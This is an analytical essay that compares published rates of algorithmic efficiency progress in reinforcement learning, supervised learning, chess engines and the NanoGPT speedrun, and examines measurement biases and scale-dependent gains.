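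Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that the published rates also measure different resources: training compute for image recognition, samples for Atari and running time for Stockfish. Counting samples can make a larger network look like a better algorithm. Hilton and colleagues estimate that in StarPilot, an infinitely wide network trained with the same learning algorithm would match their largest model in about half as many steps.

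They propose combining the costs of the agent and its environment. If N is the size of the network, E is now the number of steps in the environment, and M is the cost of simulating one step, expressed as an equivalent network size, the total cost is proportional to

(N + M) × E

Suppose a new agent has a network ten times as large as the old one's but learns from a tenth as many steps. If simulation takes no compute, both agents use the same amount. If simulating each step takes as much compute as running the larger network, the old agent uses 5.5 times as much compute as the new one. If simulation takes far more compute than either network, that ratio approaches ten.

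## Are the game rates still faster when like is compared with like?

Most of the gap between the game rates and the supervised rates disappears when they are measured over periods of similar length. Translation, a supervised task, improved as fast as Go over a single year. Over several years, sample efficiency on Atari improved at about the same rate as compute efficiency in image recognition and language modelling. The most direct comparison would use the fall in training compute needed for reinforcement learning over several years, but none of these studies measured it.

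### The published rates

The rates for Go, Dota 2, translation and image recognition at fixed accuracy levels come from Hernandez and Brown, and those for Atari and simulated control come from Dorner. The rates that are not for a fixed level come from curves fitted to many published models.

| Domain | Level held fixed | Resource | Period | Groups | Doubling time (interval, if any) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
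| Image recognition | AlexNet's accuracy | Training compute | 7 years | Several | 16 months |
| Image recognition | ResNet-50's accuracy | Training compute | 4 years | Several | 17 months |
| Image recognition | None (fitted curve) | Training compute | 2012–2022 | Many | 9 months (3.6 to 25) |
| Language models | None (fitted curve) | Training compute | 2012–2023 | Many | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) |
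| Language models | Several capability levels | Training compute | 2023–2025 | Many | 2 to 3 months |
| Translation | Seq2Seq's score | Training compute | 3 years | One company | 6 months |
| Translation | GNMT's score | Training compute | 1 year | One company | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero's strength | Training compute | 1 year | One company | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five's skill | Training compute | 2 months | One company | 25 days |
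| Atari | Scores of four older agents | Frames | 2015–2019 | Mostly DeepMind | 10 to 18 months |
| Control from simulator state | Two scores per task | Steps | Up to 5 years | Many | 5 to 24 months |
| Control from pixels | Three scores per task | Steps | 2 years | Many | 4 to 9 months |
| Chess (Stockfish) | Elo rating | Compute during play | 2013–2024 | One open-source project | 15 to 19 months |

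### Periods of the same length

AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go with one-eighth of the compute. The closest supervised equivalent is the Transformer, which matched GNMT at translation with one-ninth of the compute. Each gain took one company about a year, so in this comparison the supervised task improved slightly faster.

A single year can't show a field's usual pace if progress comes in jumps. Suppose a field becomes eight times as efficient once every four years and makes no progress in between. Its efficiency doubles every 16 months on average, which is the rate for AlexNet-level image recognition. Anyone who measures only the year with the jump will find a doubling time of 4 months, which is the rate for Go. The two published rates could therefore come from fields that improve equally fast.

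Image recognition progressed unevenly. Doubling times between neighbouring records on ImageNet ranged from 3 to 47 months, although the doubling time over seven years was 16 months. Ho and colleagues (2025) mention a comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 that implies a doubling time of about 13 days over a single month. That is half the doubling time for Dota 2, although developers train models like these partly with reinforcement learning.

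Measured over four years or more, the supervised rates up to 2023 range from 8 to 17 months and the Atari rates from 10 to 18 months. Some more recent estimates for language models are at least as fast as the rate for Go, although distillation from larger models may partly explain this.

Hernandez and Brown treated the game rates separately because they covered short periods and relied on one research group. DeepMind researchers also worked on nearly all of the 13 Atari agents that Dorner compared, yet sample efficiency took 10 to 18 months to double. Relying on one laboratory therefore doesn't necessarily produce a doubling time of 4 months, and the short periods seem the likelier explanation for the fast game rates.

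### The same resource

The Atari rates are based on frames, while most supervised rates are based on compute. The table below groups the estimates by resource and by length of period. The games columns include the control tasks and Stockfish.

| Resource | Supervised, about a year or less | Supervised, several years | Games and control, about a year or less | Games and control, several years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
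| Training compute | 4 months | 2 to 17 months | 25 days to 4 months | No estimate |
| Data or experience | No estimate | About 9 months (language) and 2 years (images), both very uncertain | No estimate | 4 to 24 months |
| Compute during use | No estimate | 13 to 15 months | No estimate | 15 to 19 months |

The empty cell in the top right matters most. The nearest substitute is the rough comparison of DQN with BBF, which suggested little or no saving in compute over eight years. That would mean reinforcement learning improves much more slowly than supervised learning. But BBF was designed to save frames, often by using more compute, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast compute efficiency could have improved if that had been the goal.

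The supervised estimates for data come from the same fitted curves as the compute estimates. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* estimates that better algorithms increased the effective size of a given set of images by about 38% a year, doubling it roughly every two years. The 95% interval runs from a 47% annual loss to a 134% gain, so it doesn't rule out zero progress, or progress much faster than the central estimate.

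The language model curve gives a faster but equally uncertain rate. The central values in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study imply that data efficiency doubled about every 9 months, while models hardly improved in their use of parameters. The fit can't reliably separate the two, because when they refitted the curve to random resamples of their models, a higher rate for data came with a lower rate for parameters. The combined compute rate stayed positive in about 95% of the resamples, which is why it has a usable interval, unlike the separate rates for data and parameters.

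The central estimates are 9 months for language and two years for images, which lie on either side of the Atari range. This is weak support for similar rates, because the intervals are wide and "data" means different things in each field. A language model can need less text because someone chose better text. An Atari agent always plays the same game, but it can get more informative frames by exploring better.

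There are also estimates over several years of the compute that game programs and image classifiers need during use. Hernandez and Brown found that ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times less compute per image after five years, a doubling time of 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with 10 times less after three and a half years, a doubling time of 13 months. Stockfish took 15 to 19 months to double its efficiency during play, so it improved slightly more slowly than the image classifiers. However, Stockfish isn't a reinforcement learning system, so this evidence is more about games than about learning algorithms.

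### Biases in the choice of tasks and dates

These rates probably all overstate progress in the wider field, because researchers measured tasks where progress was going well. Hernandez and Brown looked for tasks that had received heavy investment and where people generally agreed that capabilities had improved a lot. They picked language and games in particular because these were getting the most attention at the time. Dorner chose popular benchmarks and acknowledges that popularity probably correlates with sustained progress.

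The missing tasks are easiest to identify in reinforcement learning. Dorner wanted to include real robots but couldn't find enough results. Only one of the 31 papers that cited a 2018 set of robot benchmarks reported a result on them. If progress on neglected tasks is slower, the average rate for reinforcement learning is slower than the Atari rate. Supervised learning has neglected tasks too, so this bias makes every rate less certain but doesn't show which kind of learning improved faster.

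The choice of dates can affect one side more than the other. A period that ends just after a breakthrough will show fast progress, as both translation periods do. If the Transformer's ninefold saving over GNMT also applied at Seq2Seq's lower level of performance, the first two of the three years behind its 61-fold saving over Seq2Seq contributed

61 / 9 ≈ 7

A sevenfold saving in two years corresponds to a doubling time of about 9 months. Ending the period one year earlier would therefore have lengthened the doubling time from 6 months to 9. This calculation is rough because the two savings apply to different scores and to Transformers of different sizes.

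Progress on Atari was also uneven. Dorner found only marginal progress during 2016, then rapid gains after researchers introduced agents that predict the whole distribution of future rewards, starting with C51 in 2017. A one-year period could have shown almost no progress or a very short doubling time, depending on when it started. The Go result has no surrounding years to average it with, so this bias affects it much more than it affects the long series.

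### Counting only the final run

The published savings leave out the experiments researchers ran before the final one. Suppose an old method takes 10 trial runs of 100 units each, and a new one takes 50 trial runs of 20 units each. The new method's final run uses a fifth as many units as the old one's, but developing either method takes 1,000 units in total.

This bias can go either way. Hernandez and Brown point out that some improvements let a network train well under a wider range of settings, so researchers need fewer trials, and counting only the final run misses that saving. Automated searches for better network designs have the opposite effect, because they use a lot of compute outside the final run.

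EfficientNet came from such a search, but including it hardly changes the long-run rate for image recognition. The doubling time between the endpoints is 15.4 months with EfficientNet and 15.5 months without it, when the series ends with ShuffleNet v2 and a 25-fold saving over six years.

On Atari, the bias probably makes progress look faster. The retuned Rainbow needed far fewer frames in its final run, but papers often don't report the frames researchers use to search for better settings. Dorner notes that these unreported frames may matter less for real-world uses if developers can tune their agents in simulation first.

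The distortion is largest in Dota 2, where OpenAI Five's total includes development work and the Rerun's doesn't. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero don't have this mismatch, so it can't explain the Go rate.

### The choice of performance level

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* argues that an easy target makes algorithms look less important, because early models can reach it with a modest increase in compute. An early model might need almost unlimited compute to reach a very hard target, so the measured progress becomes enormous. EfficientNet matched AlexNet's accuracy seven years after AlexNet achieved it, whereas AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five were still near the best of their time when their successors matched them. The published comparison therefore uses an old, fairly easy target for vision and new, hard ones for games, which probably exaggerates the games' lead.

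Simulated control fits the same pattern. In all five tasks where agents learned from the simulator's state, Dorner found a shorter doubling time at the higher of the two scores. For the four-legged "ant", the doubling time fell from 16 months to 12. The series for a higher score starts later, when an algorithm first reaches that score, so it covers a shorter period, which may explain part of the difference. Atari shows the reverse, with doubling times of 10 or 11 months for the two weakest target agents and 15 to 18 months for the two strongest.

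Some of the variation between levels is noise. To check their fitted curve, Ho and colleagues looked directly at how much compute later language models needed to match three older ones. The doubling times were 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. The losses counted as matching overlapped for Megatron-LM (2.87 to 3.06) and GPT-2 (2.79 to 2.93). Two nearly identical targets therefore gave rates that differed by a factor of 2.5, about as much as the Go rate differs from the fast end of the Atari range.

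### How far the estimates agree

Hernandez and Brown give no statistical intervals for Go or Dota 2. Dorner's ranges show how the rate varies between targets, not the uncertainty in any one rate. Only the fitted curves for image recognition and language models have intervals that we can compare with the other rates.

The Atari range of 10 to 18 months lies within the interval for image recognition (3.6 to 25 months) and partly overlaps the interval for language models (4.5 to 14.3 months). Go's 4 months is also within the image recognition interval but just below the language model interval. Dota 2's 25 days is far below both.

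Overlap between such wide intervals is poor evidence that the two rates are equal. The interval for image recognition includes doubling times of both 4 and 24 months. Over five years, a 4-month doubling time gives a saving of about 33,000-fold, while a 24-month doubling time gives less than 6-fold. The evidence is compatible with equal rates and with a large difference in either direction.

Several researchers have nevertheless judged the rates to be similar. Dorner concludes that sample efficiency in reinforcement learning improved "at rates comparable to progress in algorithmic efficiency in deep learning". The main figure available for comparison was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition, so this judgement compares a reduction in the game frames needed for training with a reduction in the compute needed.

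Ho and colleagues say that their rate for language models, 8.4 months, falls within the range of confidence intervals for computer vision and for Dorner's results. But Dorner didn't report confidence intervals, and 8.4 months is slightly faster than any of Dorner's main rates for Atari. It falls within the range of 5 to 18 months that Ho and colleagues quote only because that range includes some of the control tasks.

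Hernandez and Brown suspected that similar measurements would show similar rates of progress in image recognition, language and games, although they had measured much faster progress in games. They offered this as an impression, and were more confident that rates would be similar at different performance levels on a single task.

Later summaries mostly repeat these estimates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) combines image classification, game-playing and language modelling in one estimate of a tenfold gain in training efficiency every 2 to 5 years, which is a doubling time of 7 to 18 months. At the published rates, a tenfold gain would take 13 months for Go and 83 days for Dota 2, both faster than the report's range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a general rate of two- to sixfold a year from a single 2024 study, with no separate figure for games.

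Erdil and colleagues compared the two fields in 2024, giving a doubling time of 9 months for computer vision and 11 months for sample efficiency in reinforcement learning. They took the first figure from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* and the second from Dorner, so their comparison isn't a new test. They also describe these doubling times as rough averages over many problems, some of which improve much faster than others.

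A direct test would need new training runs. Dorner proposes reproducing old agents and tuning each to reach a fixed score in as few frames as possible, so that later agents don't look more efficient merely because researchers had become more interested in saving frames. Tuning the same agents separately to save compute, and recording how much they used, would supply the missing multi-year rate for training compute.

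## Do the measured gains depend on how much compute is used?

In language models, the measured gains probably do depend on how much compute is used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed for small training runs less than 100-fold, but cut it about 3,360-fold for runs as large as those of 2023. At these rates, efficiency doubled every 20 months or more for small runs and about every 11 months for large ones. The 3,360-fold figure is extrapolated from very small models and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In chess, newer programs need much less computation even on old, slow computers, so their progress doesn't seem to be mainly an adaptation to bigger machines. On Atari games, some gains grow as training gets longer and others disappear.

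### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published language models. They started with ablations, experiments that change one component of a system and measure the effect. They compared how much compute older and newer versions of a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

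| Newer component | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

Multiplying such savings together can overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted 3.55-fold reduction in compute for the modern version, but the measured reduction was only 1.33-fold. An old component may work worse in a modern model than in an old one, which they compare to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes,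 while comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM design, saved 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other research for three things they hadn't tested: twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. The total is

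7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

That leaves a 290-fold gap to the 22,000-fold estimate.

### Transformers against LSTMs

The gap could close if some inventions save more compute in larger runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. For each design, they fitted a scaling law to the best loss at each level of compute C:

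L − E = A / C^α

They set E, the irreducible loss, to 1.9. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If we set the two losses equal and solve for the LSTM's compute, the Transformer's saving is proportional to

C^(0.093 / 0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. According to the fitted curves, it needed about 77 times less at the compute levels of 2017, the year it appeared.

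Most later changes showed no such pattern. The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. Taken literally, the small difference between them would only double the saving from the newer components as compute grew by seven orders of magnitude. The choice of optimizer also had little effect on the exponent.

The other scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a tenfold increase in compute makes the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference from published formulas instead of training models. The two rules do about equally well near 10^20 FLOP,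 but at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP the newer one reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Counting this saving as a gain assumes that developers followed the older rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical training compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that replacing LSTMs with Transformers trained under the older rule reduces the compute needed 352-fold, switching to the newer rule reduces it another 3.7-fold, and the changes that don't depend on scale reduce it another 2.6-fold. The combined reduction, calculated before rounding, is 3,360-fold. Because the reductions multiply, they compare contributions on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. An earlier version of the paper, summarized in MIT FutureTech's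 *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gave 91% for the larger compute budgets of 2025.

A 3,360-fold saving over 11 years gives a doubling time of

132 months × ln 2 / ln 3,360 ≈ 11 months

Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap to the 22,000-fold estimate at 6.5-fold, but they compare different periods. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold saving covers 2014 to 2023, while the 3,360-fold saving covers 2012 to 2023. At the annual rate of 2.83-fold that Gundlach and colleagues quote for Ho and colleagues' study, the saving over 11 years would be about 93,000-fold, which leaves a gap of about 28-fold. Better data could account for some of this gap.

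The main weakness is that the models were small. The experiments reached roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and over that range a small error in an exponent causes a very large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the gap between the two exponents 25% narrower or wider, a change of less than 0.007, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured.

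| Estimate | Saving, 2012–2023 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Small scale, including untested components | 76× | 21 months |
| 2023 scale, narrower exponent gap | 485× | 15 months |
| 2023 scale, main estimate | 3,360× | 11 months |
| 2023 scale, wider exponent gap | 35,860× | 9 months |

If they instead change the exponent and leave the coefficient A alone, the total ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. That test is less informative because it also changes the losses predicted for the runs they carried out. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the saving in both tests.

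The statistical error in each fitted exponent is at most 0.001, but tuning is a bigger concern. Researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than the one in the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues note that plain gradient descent seemed much worse than adaptive optimizers for Transformers until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. Gundlach's team did check the number of layers, and found that two-layer LSTMs did worse than single-layer ones at every size. They trained all the models on the same dataset, so the experiments don't show whether gains from better data depend on scale.

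### Comparing with Atari at a fixed target

The doubling time for language models is 11 months at 2023 scale, near the fast end of Dorner's range of 10 to 18 months for Atari. At small scale it is 21 months, which is slower than anything in that range.

The small-scale figure is the closer match to Dorner's Atari results. Dorner used the scores of older agents as fixed targets, just as Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy. Such targets don't become harder as budgets grow, so the resulting rates leave out savings that appear only in larger runs. Ho and colleagues' fitted curve instead follows models whose training compute rises over time. The supervised rates for fixed or small-scale targets are 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy, 18 months for the small language models that Patel and Han trained, and 21 months for the small-scale figure. Compared with these, Atari progress was typical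 or somewhat faster, although it is measured in frames rather than compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a different small-scale figure, using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. From 2017 to 2025, the saving was 21,400-fold if compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The saving doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Thirteen months is well inside the Atari range, but nearly all of the 155-fold saving comes from the Transformer, so measured progress would be much slower over a period that began just after the Transformer appeared.

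### The choice of reference algorithm

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm we compare with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who uses the same algorithm every year, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, but increases its training compute at the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year. The model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, because the Transformer's lead widens with compute. Its advantage over a dense Transformer, which runs the whole network for every token, stays at twofold, so the growth rate is 0%.

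A trend measured against an old method can therefore continue indefinitely without any new inventions, so it doesn't guarantee that next year's algorithms will be better than this year's.

The 0% figure assumes that a mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by twofold at every scale. Forethought cites one study that reports a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that reports a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the saving grows with compute. If either is right, the developer's models would also show progress against a dense Transformer. But their growth rate would still be zero when measured against the same mixture-of-experts design.

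Dorner's fixed targets avoid this problem, since researchers can't meet a fixed target more efficiently by training a larger model of the same kind. But the measured gain still depends on which older agent is used for comparison. BBF needed up to 500 times fewer frames than DQN but only 20 times fewer than Rainbow. Because the two comparisons differ in both the older agent and the target score, they don't show whether BBF's advantage shrinks at higher scores.

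### Old and new chess programs on old and new computers

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) raised a similar question about chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* A modern program plays much better than an old one partly because its software is better and partly because computers are faster. But its designers also wrote the software for faster computers, so some of the software improvement might be worth little on an old machine. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to separate these effects.

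He proposed two matches between an old and a new program. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter slows the new program down until the two are equally strong. In the second, the new program runs on its own hardware, and the old one gets extra time until it catches up. Suppose the new program needs only 1% of the old machine's compute in the first match, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's compute in the second. The new software then reduces the compute needed 100-fold at the old level of play and 10,000-fold at the new one, and the difference reflects adaptation to bigger computers.

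Michael Hippke had already tried something close to the slowed-down match in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He limited how many positions the program Stockfish 8 could search and estimated which old computers would have been fast enough to search that many. He found that Stockfish 8 could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary PC from 1994, three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him. He estimated that modern algorithms were worth about ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. The advantage was smaller on machines from the 1980s.

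Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used measured chess speeds instead of general processor ratings and moved the date to 1997. PCs running the programs of their own time reached Kasparov's level only around 2006. Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, so if it needed 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the programs of 2006, efficiency doubled every 12 to 18 months. This estimate is rough because Hippke's match between computer speeds and years could be off by a factor of a few.

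The follow-up also shows how much the benefit of extra compute varies. Halving Stockfish 8's compute lowered its rating by 14 Elo points when it searched 17.5 million positions per move, but by 335 points when it searched 8,500. The efficiency series for Stockfish that Erdil and colleagues calculated assumes a 99-point loss per halving at every level, so it can't be accurate for both fast and slow machines.

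Hippke tried Rebel, a leading program of the 1990s, for the match in which the old program gets extra time. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Rebel lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish. Given their ratings, he expected only one draw in about 2,200 games, so he couldn't measure the gap. With a closer pair, he found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. That is five doublings in about eight years, or one every 19 months. These games lasted 30 seconds or less, and longer ones might give a different result.

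If chess progress were mainly adaptation to bigger computers, the new program should save much less compute when it runs on old hardware. Hippke's results show no sign of this. The doubling times were 12 to 18 months on old hardware and 19 months on new. But these figures come from different programs and different decades. A proper test would match the same two programs on both old and new hardware, and Hippke completed only one match for each pair.

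Fichte, Hecher and Szeider made a similar comparison for SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a logical formula can be made true. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, they compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware. This also counts against the idea that new software is useful only on new machines.

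### Do reinforcement learning gains depend on scale?

Most of these chess programs relied on handwritten rules, so they are weak evidence about learning algorithms. Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, whose neural network learned by self-play, like AlphaZero's. Leela needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of about 3,000. It did worse than Stockfish 8 on slow machines but slightly better on fast ones. The advantage of a learned program over a handwritten one therefore seems to grow with the compute available during play.

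Go may be different. A commenter on Christiano's proposal points out that KataGo reached a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with only one playout per move, while older programs couldn't reach that rank even on large clusters. KataGo needs little compute during play because its developers had already used a great deal to train it. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that took more compute to produce than an old program's designers had available, and by that rule KataGo's network wouldn't count.

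The eightfold saving in training compute from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero in Go was measured at only one level of play, so we can't tell whether it would be larger or smaller in longer runs. Jones, and separately Neumann and Gros, plotted curves for smaller board games over a wide range of compute, but each set of curves covers only one algorithm, and a gain that depends on scale appears only as a difference in slope between two algorithms' curves.

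The clearest evidence on Atari of a gain that grows with scale comes from Korkmaz, who found that C51 and IQN had lower median scores than Dueling DQN when trained on few frames, though they do very well with many. Researchers who tested only on the small budget would have rejected methods that work well on the large one. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a language model algorithm could likewise look worse in small tests and still be better at scale.

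Other Atari gains shrink with scale, as SR-SPR's lead over SPR did. Methods like SR-SPR get more out of scarce experience, so it makes sense that they help less when experience is abundant. There is no reason to expect gains from methods that save compute to shrink in the same way.

Some older agents may be unable to use extra compute. BBF scored lower when Feigenbaum and colleagues enlarged its single network, although averaging five networks helped. If an old method's score stops rising, no amount of compute lets it match a better one, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Agents like these learn to predict future rewards, and a way for them to benefit from larger networks could be a scale-dependent gain comparable to the Transformer. The choice of test budget would also matter, as it did when Zheng and colleagues compared network sizes in Craftax.

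### Did growing compute shape the algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress might slow sharply if compute stopped growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that past gains were greater for large runs, but explain this differently in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an analysis of how AI could speed up AI research.

They first show why the bias matters. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms by training compute, so doubling either one doubles capability. In an extreme alternative,

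capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

If algorithms and compute both start at 10, capability is 100. Doubling only the algorithms leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use them fully. Doubling both raises it to 400. In this example, better algorithms soon stop helping unless compute grows too.

However, researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep getting larger. With a fixed compute budget, they would have little reason to look for methods that work only at a much larger scale, and no way to test them. Cunningham and colleagues argue that under a long-term limit on compute, research might turn to making better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, progress at small scale has been slow partly because researchers have put little effort into it. Cunningham and colleagues don't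 test this possibility.

Cunningham and colleagues do mention one figure that fits. The training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, halving about every 9 months. That is much faster than Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale estimate, even though the Transformer was already in use when the period began. Cunningham and colleagues credit the fall to better algorithms but give no source for the number, and faster chips can also reduce training time.

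Chess programmers have had the same incentives. Christiano noted that running a new program on old hardware understates progress if people have stopped trying to make programs run well on such hardware, and Hippke thought that nobody was optimizing Stockfish for very slow machines. Atari research comes closest to deliberately working with a small budget. On Atari 100K, researchers have kept finding ways for agents to learn more from two hours of play. But that budget limits the number of frames, not the compute spent on each one, so the benchmark doesn't show how fast researchers would progress if compute were fixed.

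## Do gains come fastest when a task is new, and then slow?

Gains often come fastest soon after people start competing to do a task more efficiently, which may be years after it was first done. In a public race to train a small language model on fixed hardware, which began five years after the original model appeared, the record time halved about every two months at first and about every 13 months later. Progress on Atari stalled and then recovered, while solvers for one class of optimization problem doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. Slowdowns after early gains therefore also happen outside reinforcement learning, but not in every field.

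The doubling times for Go and Dota 2 both come from the period just after a program first beat the best human players. If gains are usually largest in that period, these rates would be a poor forecast of later progress, even in the same two games.

### Why early gains might be larger

A team that wants to be the first to do a task has little reason to limit how much compute it uses. Later teams know that the task is possible and can remove what turns out to be unnecessary. In Dota 2, the Rerun used less compute partly because it didn't repeat the changes that OpenAI had made during the original run. Researchers also tend to find the easiest reductions first, so each further halving of compute takes more work.

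Attention can arrive suddenly too. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is new, the number of people working on its central projects can grow much faster than the number working on related problems, because it starts from a lower base. They describe progress with an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The first might take one month, the second two and the third four. In that case, efficiency can keep doubling at a steady pace only if effort keeps growing. A burst of progress followed by a slowdown could mean that ideas are getting harder to find, or that many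 people started working on the task and then left.

Some resources also have a minimum. Dorner illustrates this with a simulated two-legged walker that learns from pixels. The number of samples needed to reach a score of 400 halved every five months, and at that rate a single sample would be enough within six and a half years. That is 78 months, or 15.6 halvings, so the best agent at the time must have needed about

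2^(78 / 5) ≈ 50,000 samples

Dorner thinks that learning consistent behaviour from one sample is most likely impossible, so the trend has to end sooner. If the true minimum were 1,000 samples, the trend would end after 28 months. DQN started much further from such a minimum, since its 200 million frames on Atari could halve more than 17 times before reaching 1,000. How soon a minimum matters depends on the task and the starting point, and supervised learning has minimums too.

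### DawnBench

Two supervised learning contests show what happens when people suddenly start competing on cost or speed. In DawnBench, entrants trained image classifiers to ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, or 184-fold, in less than a year. Dorner notes that another of the initial entries cost only $1,113, which would make the reduction 88-fold. Hernandez and Brown date the cheapest run to September 2017, but Dorner puts the whole drop between October 2017 and September 2018. Over those 11 months, the cost halved every six or seven weeks.

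Most of this was probably not algorithmic progress. The cost in dollars also falls when cloud computing gets cheaper, chips improve or software uses the chips more fully. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed only ten times fewer operations than ResNet-50 for the same accuracy. If the DawnBench entrants did no better, the other causes cut the cost at least ninefold. Training time is even harder to interpret. One entry cut it from over ten days to 18 minutes, about 808-fold, but reduced the cost only about ninefold.

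The DawnBench figures fit the idea that the first year of competition brings large savings, but they stop after that year, so they can't show whether gains slowed afterward.

### The race to train GPT-2

The NanoGPT speedrun has a longer history, and fewer things change at once. Contestants race to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target comes from a 2024 replication of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Jordan (2024) lists the records and their dates in *Modded-NanoGPT*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, extends the history to March 2026, when the total reached 77 records from 36 contributors.

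| Period | Record time, minutes | Speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May to 4 October 2024 | 45 to 24.9 | 1.8× | 5 months |
| 4 October 2024 to 26 January 2025 | 24.9 to 2.93 | 8.5× | 1.2 months |
| 26 January to 25 May 2025 | 3.01 to 2.98 | 1.01× | 19 years |
| 25 May 2025 to March 2026 | 2.98 to 1.43 | 2.1× | 9 months |

The third period starts at 3.01 minutes instead of 2.93 because the organizers changed the timing rules and updated the software, then timed the same record again.

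In the first eight months, training became 15 times faster, or about 60-fold per year. Over the next 14 months or so, it became only another 2.1 times faster, or 1.9-fold per year. Progress slowed greatly, but not steadily. The fastest progress began in October 2024, after four months with only two new records. Contributors then set 18 more in 16 weeks, so a rush of attention explains the timing better than easy ideas gradually running out.

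The slowdown wasn't permanent either. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. A commenter on the post had thought the contest was saturated. The record time halved again within a year of June 2025, although a trend fitted that month would have implied almost no further progress.

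Most of the speedup seems to have come from using less compute. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' study of language models, estimates that savings unrelated to the number of operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest. AI models produced the compute estimates behind this figure, but the contest's own numbers are consistent with it. By May 2025, the record run used 0.73 billion tokens, down from 10 billion in the original run. This 14-fold reduction in text is close to the 15-fold reduction in time.

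### Old ideas in a new contest

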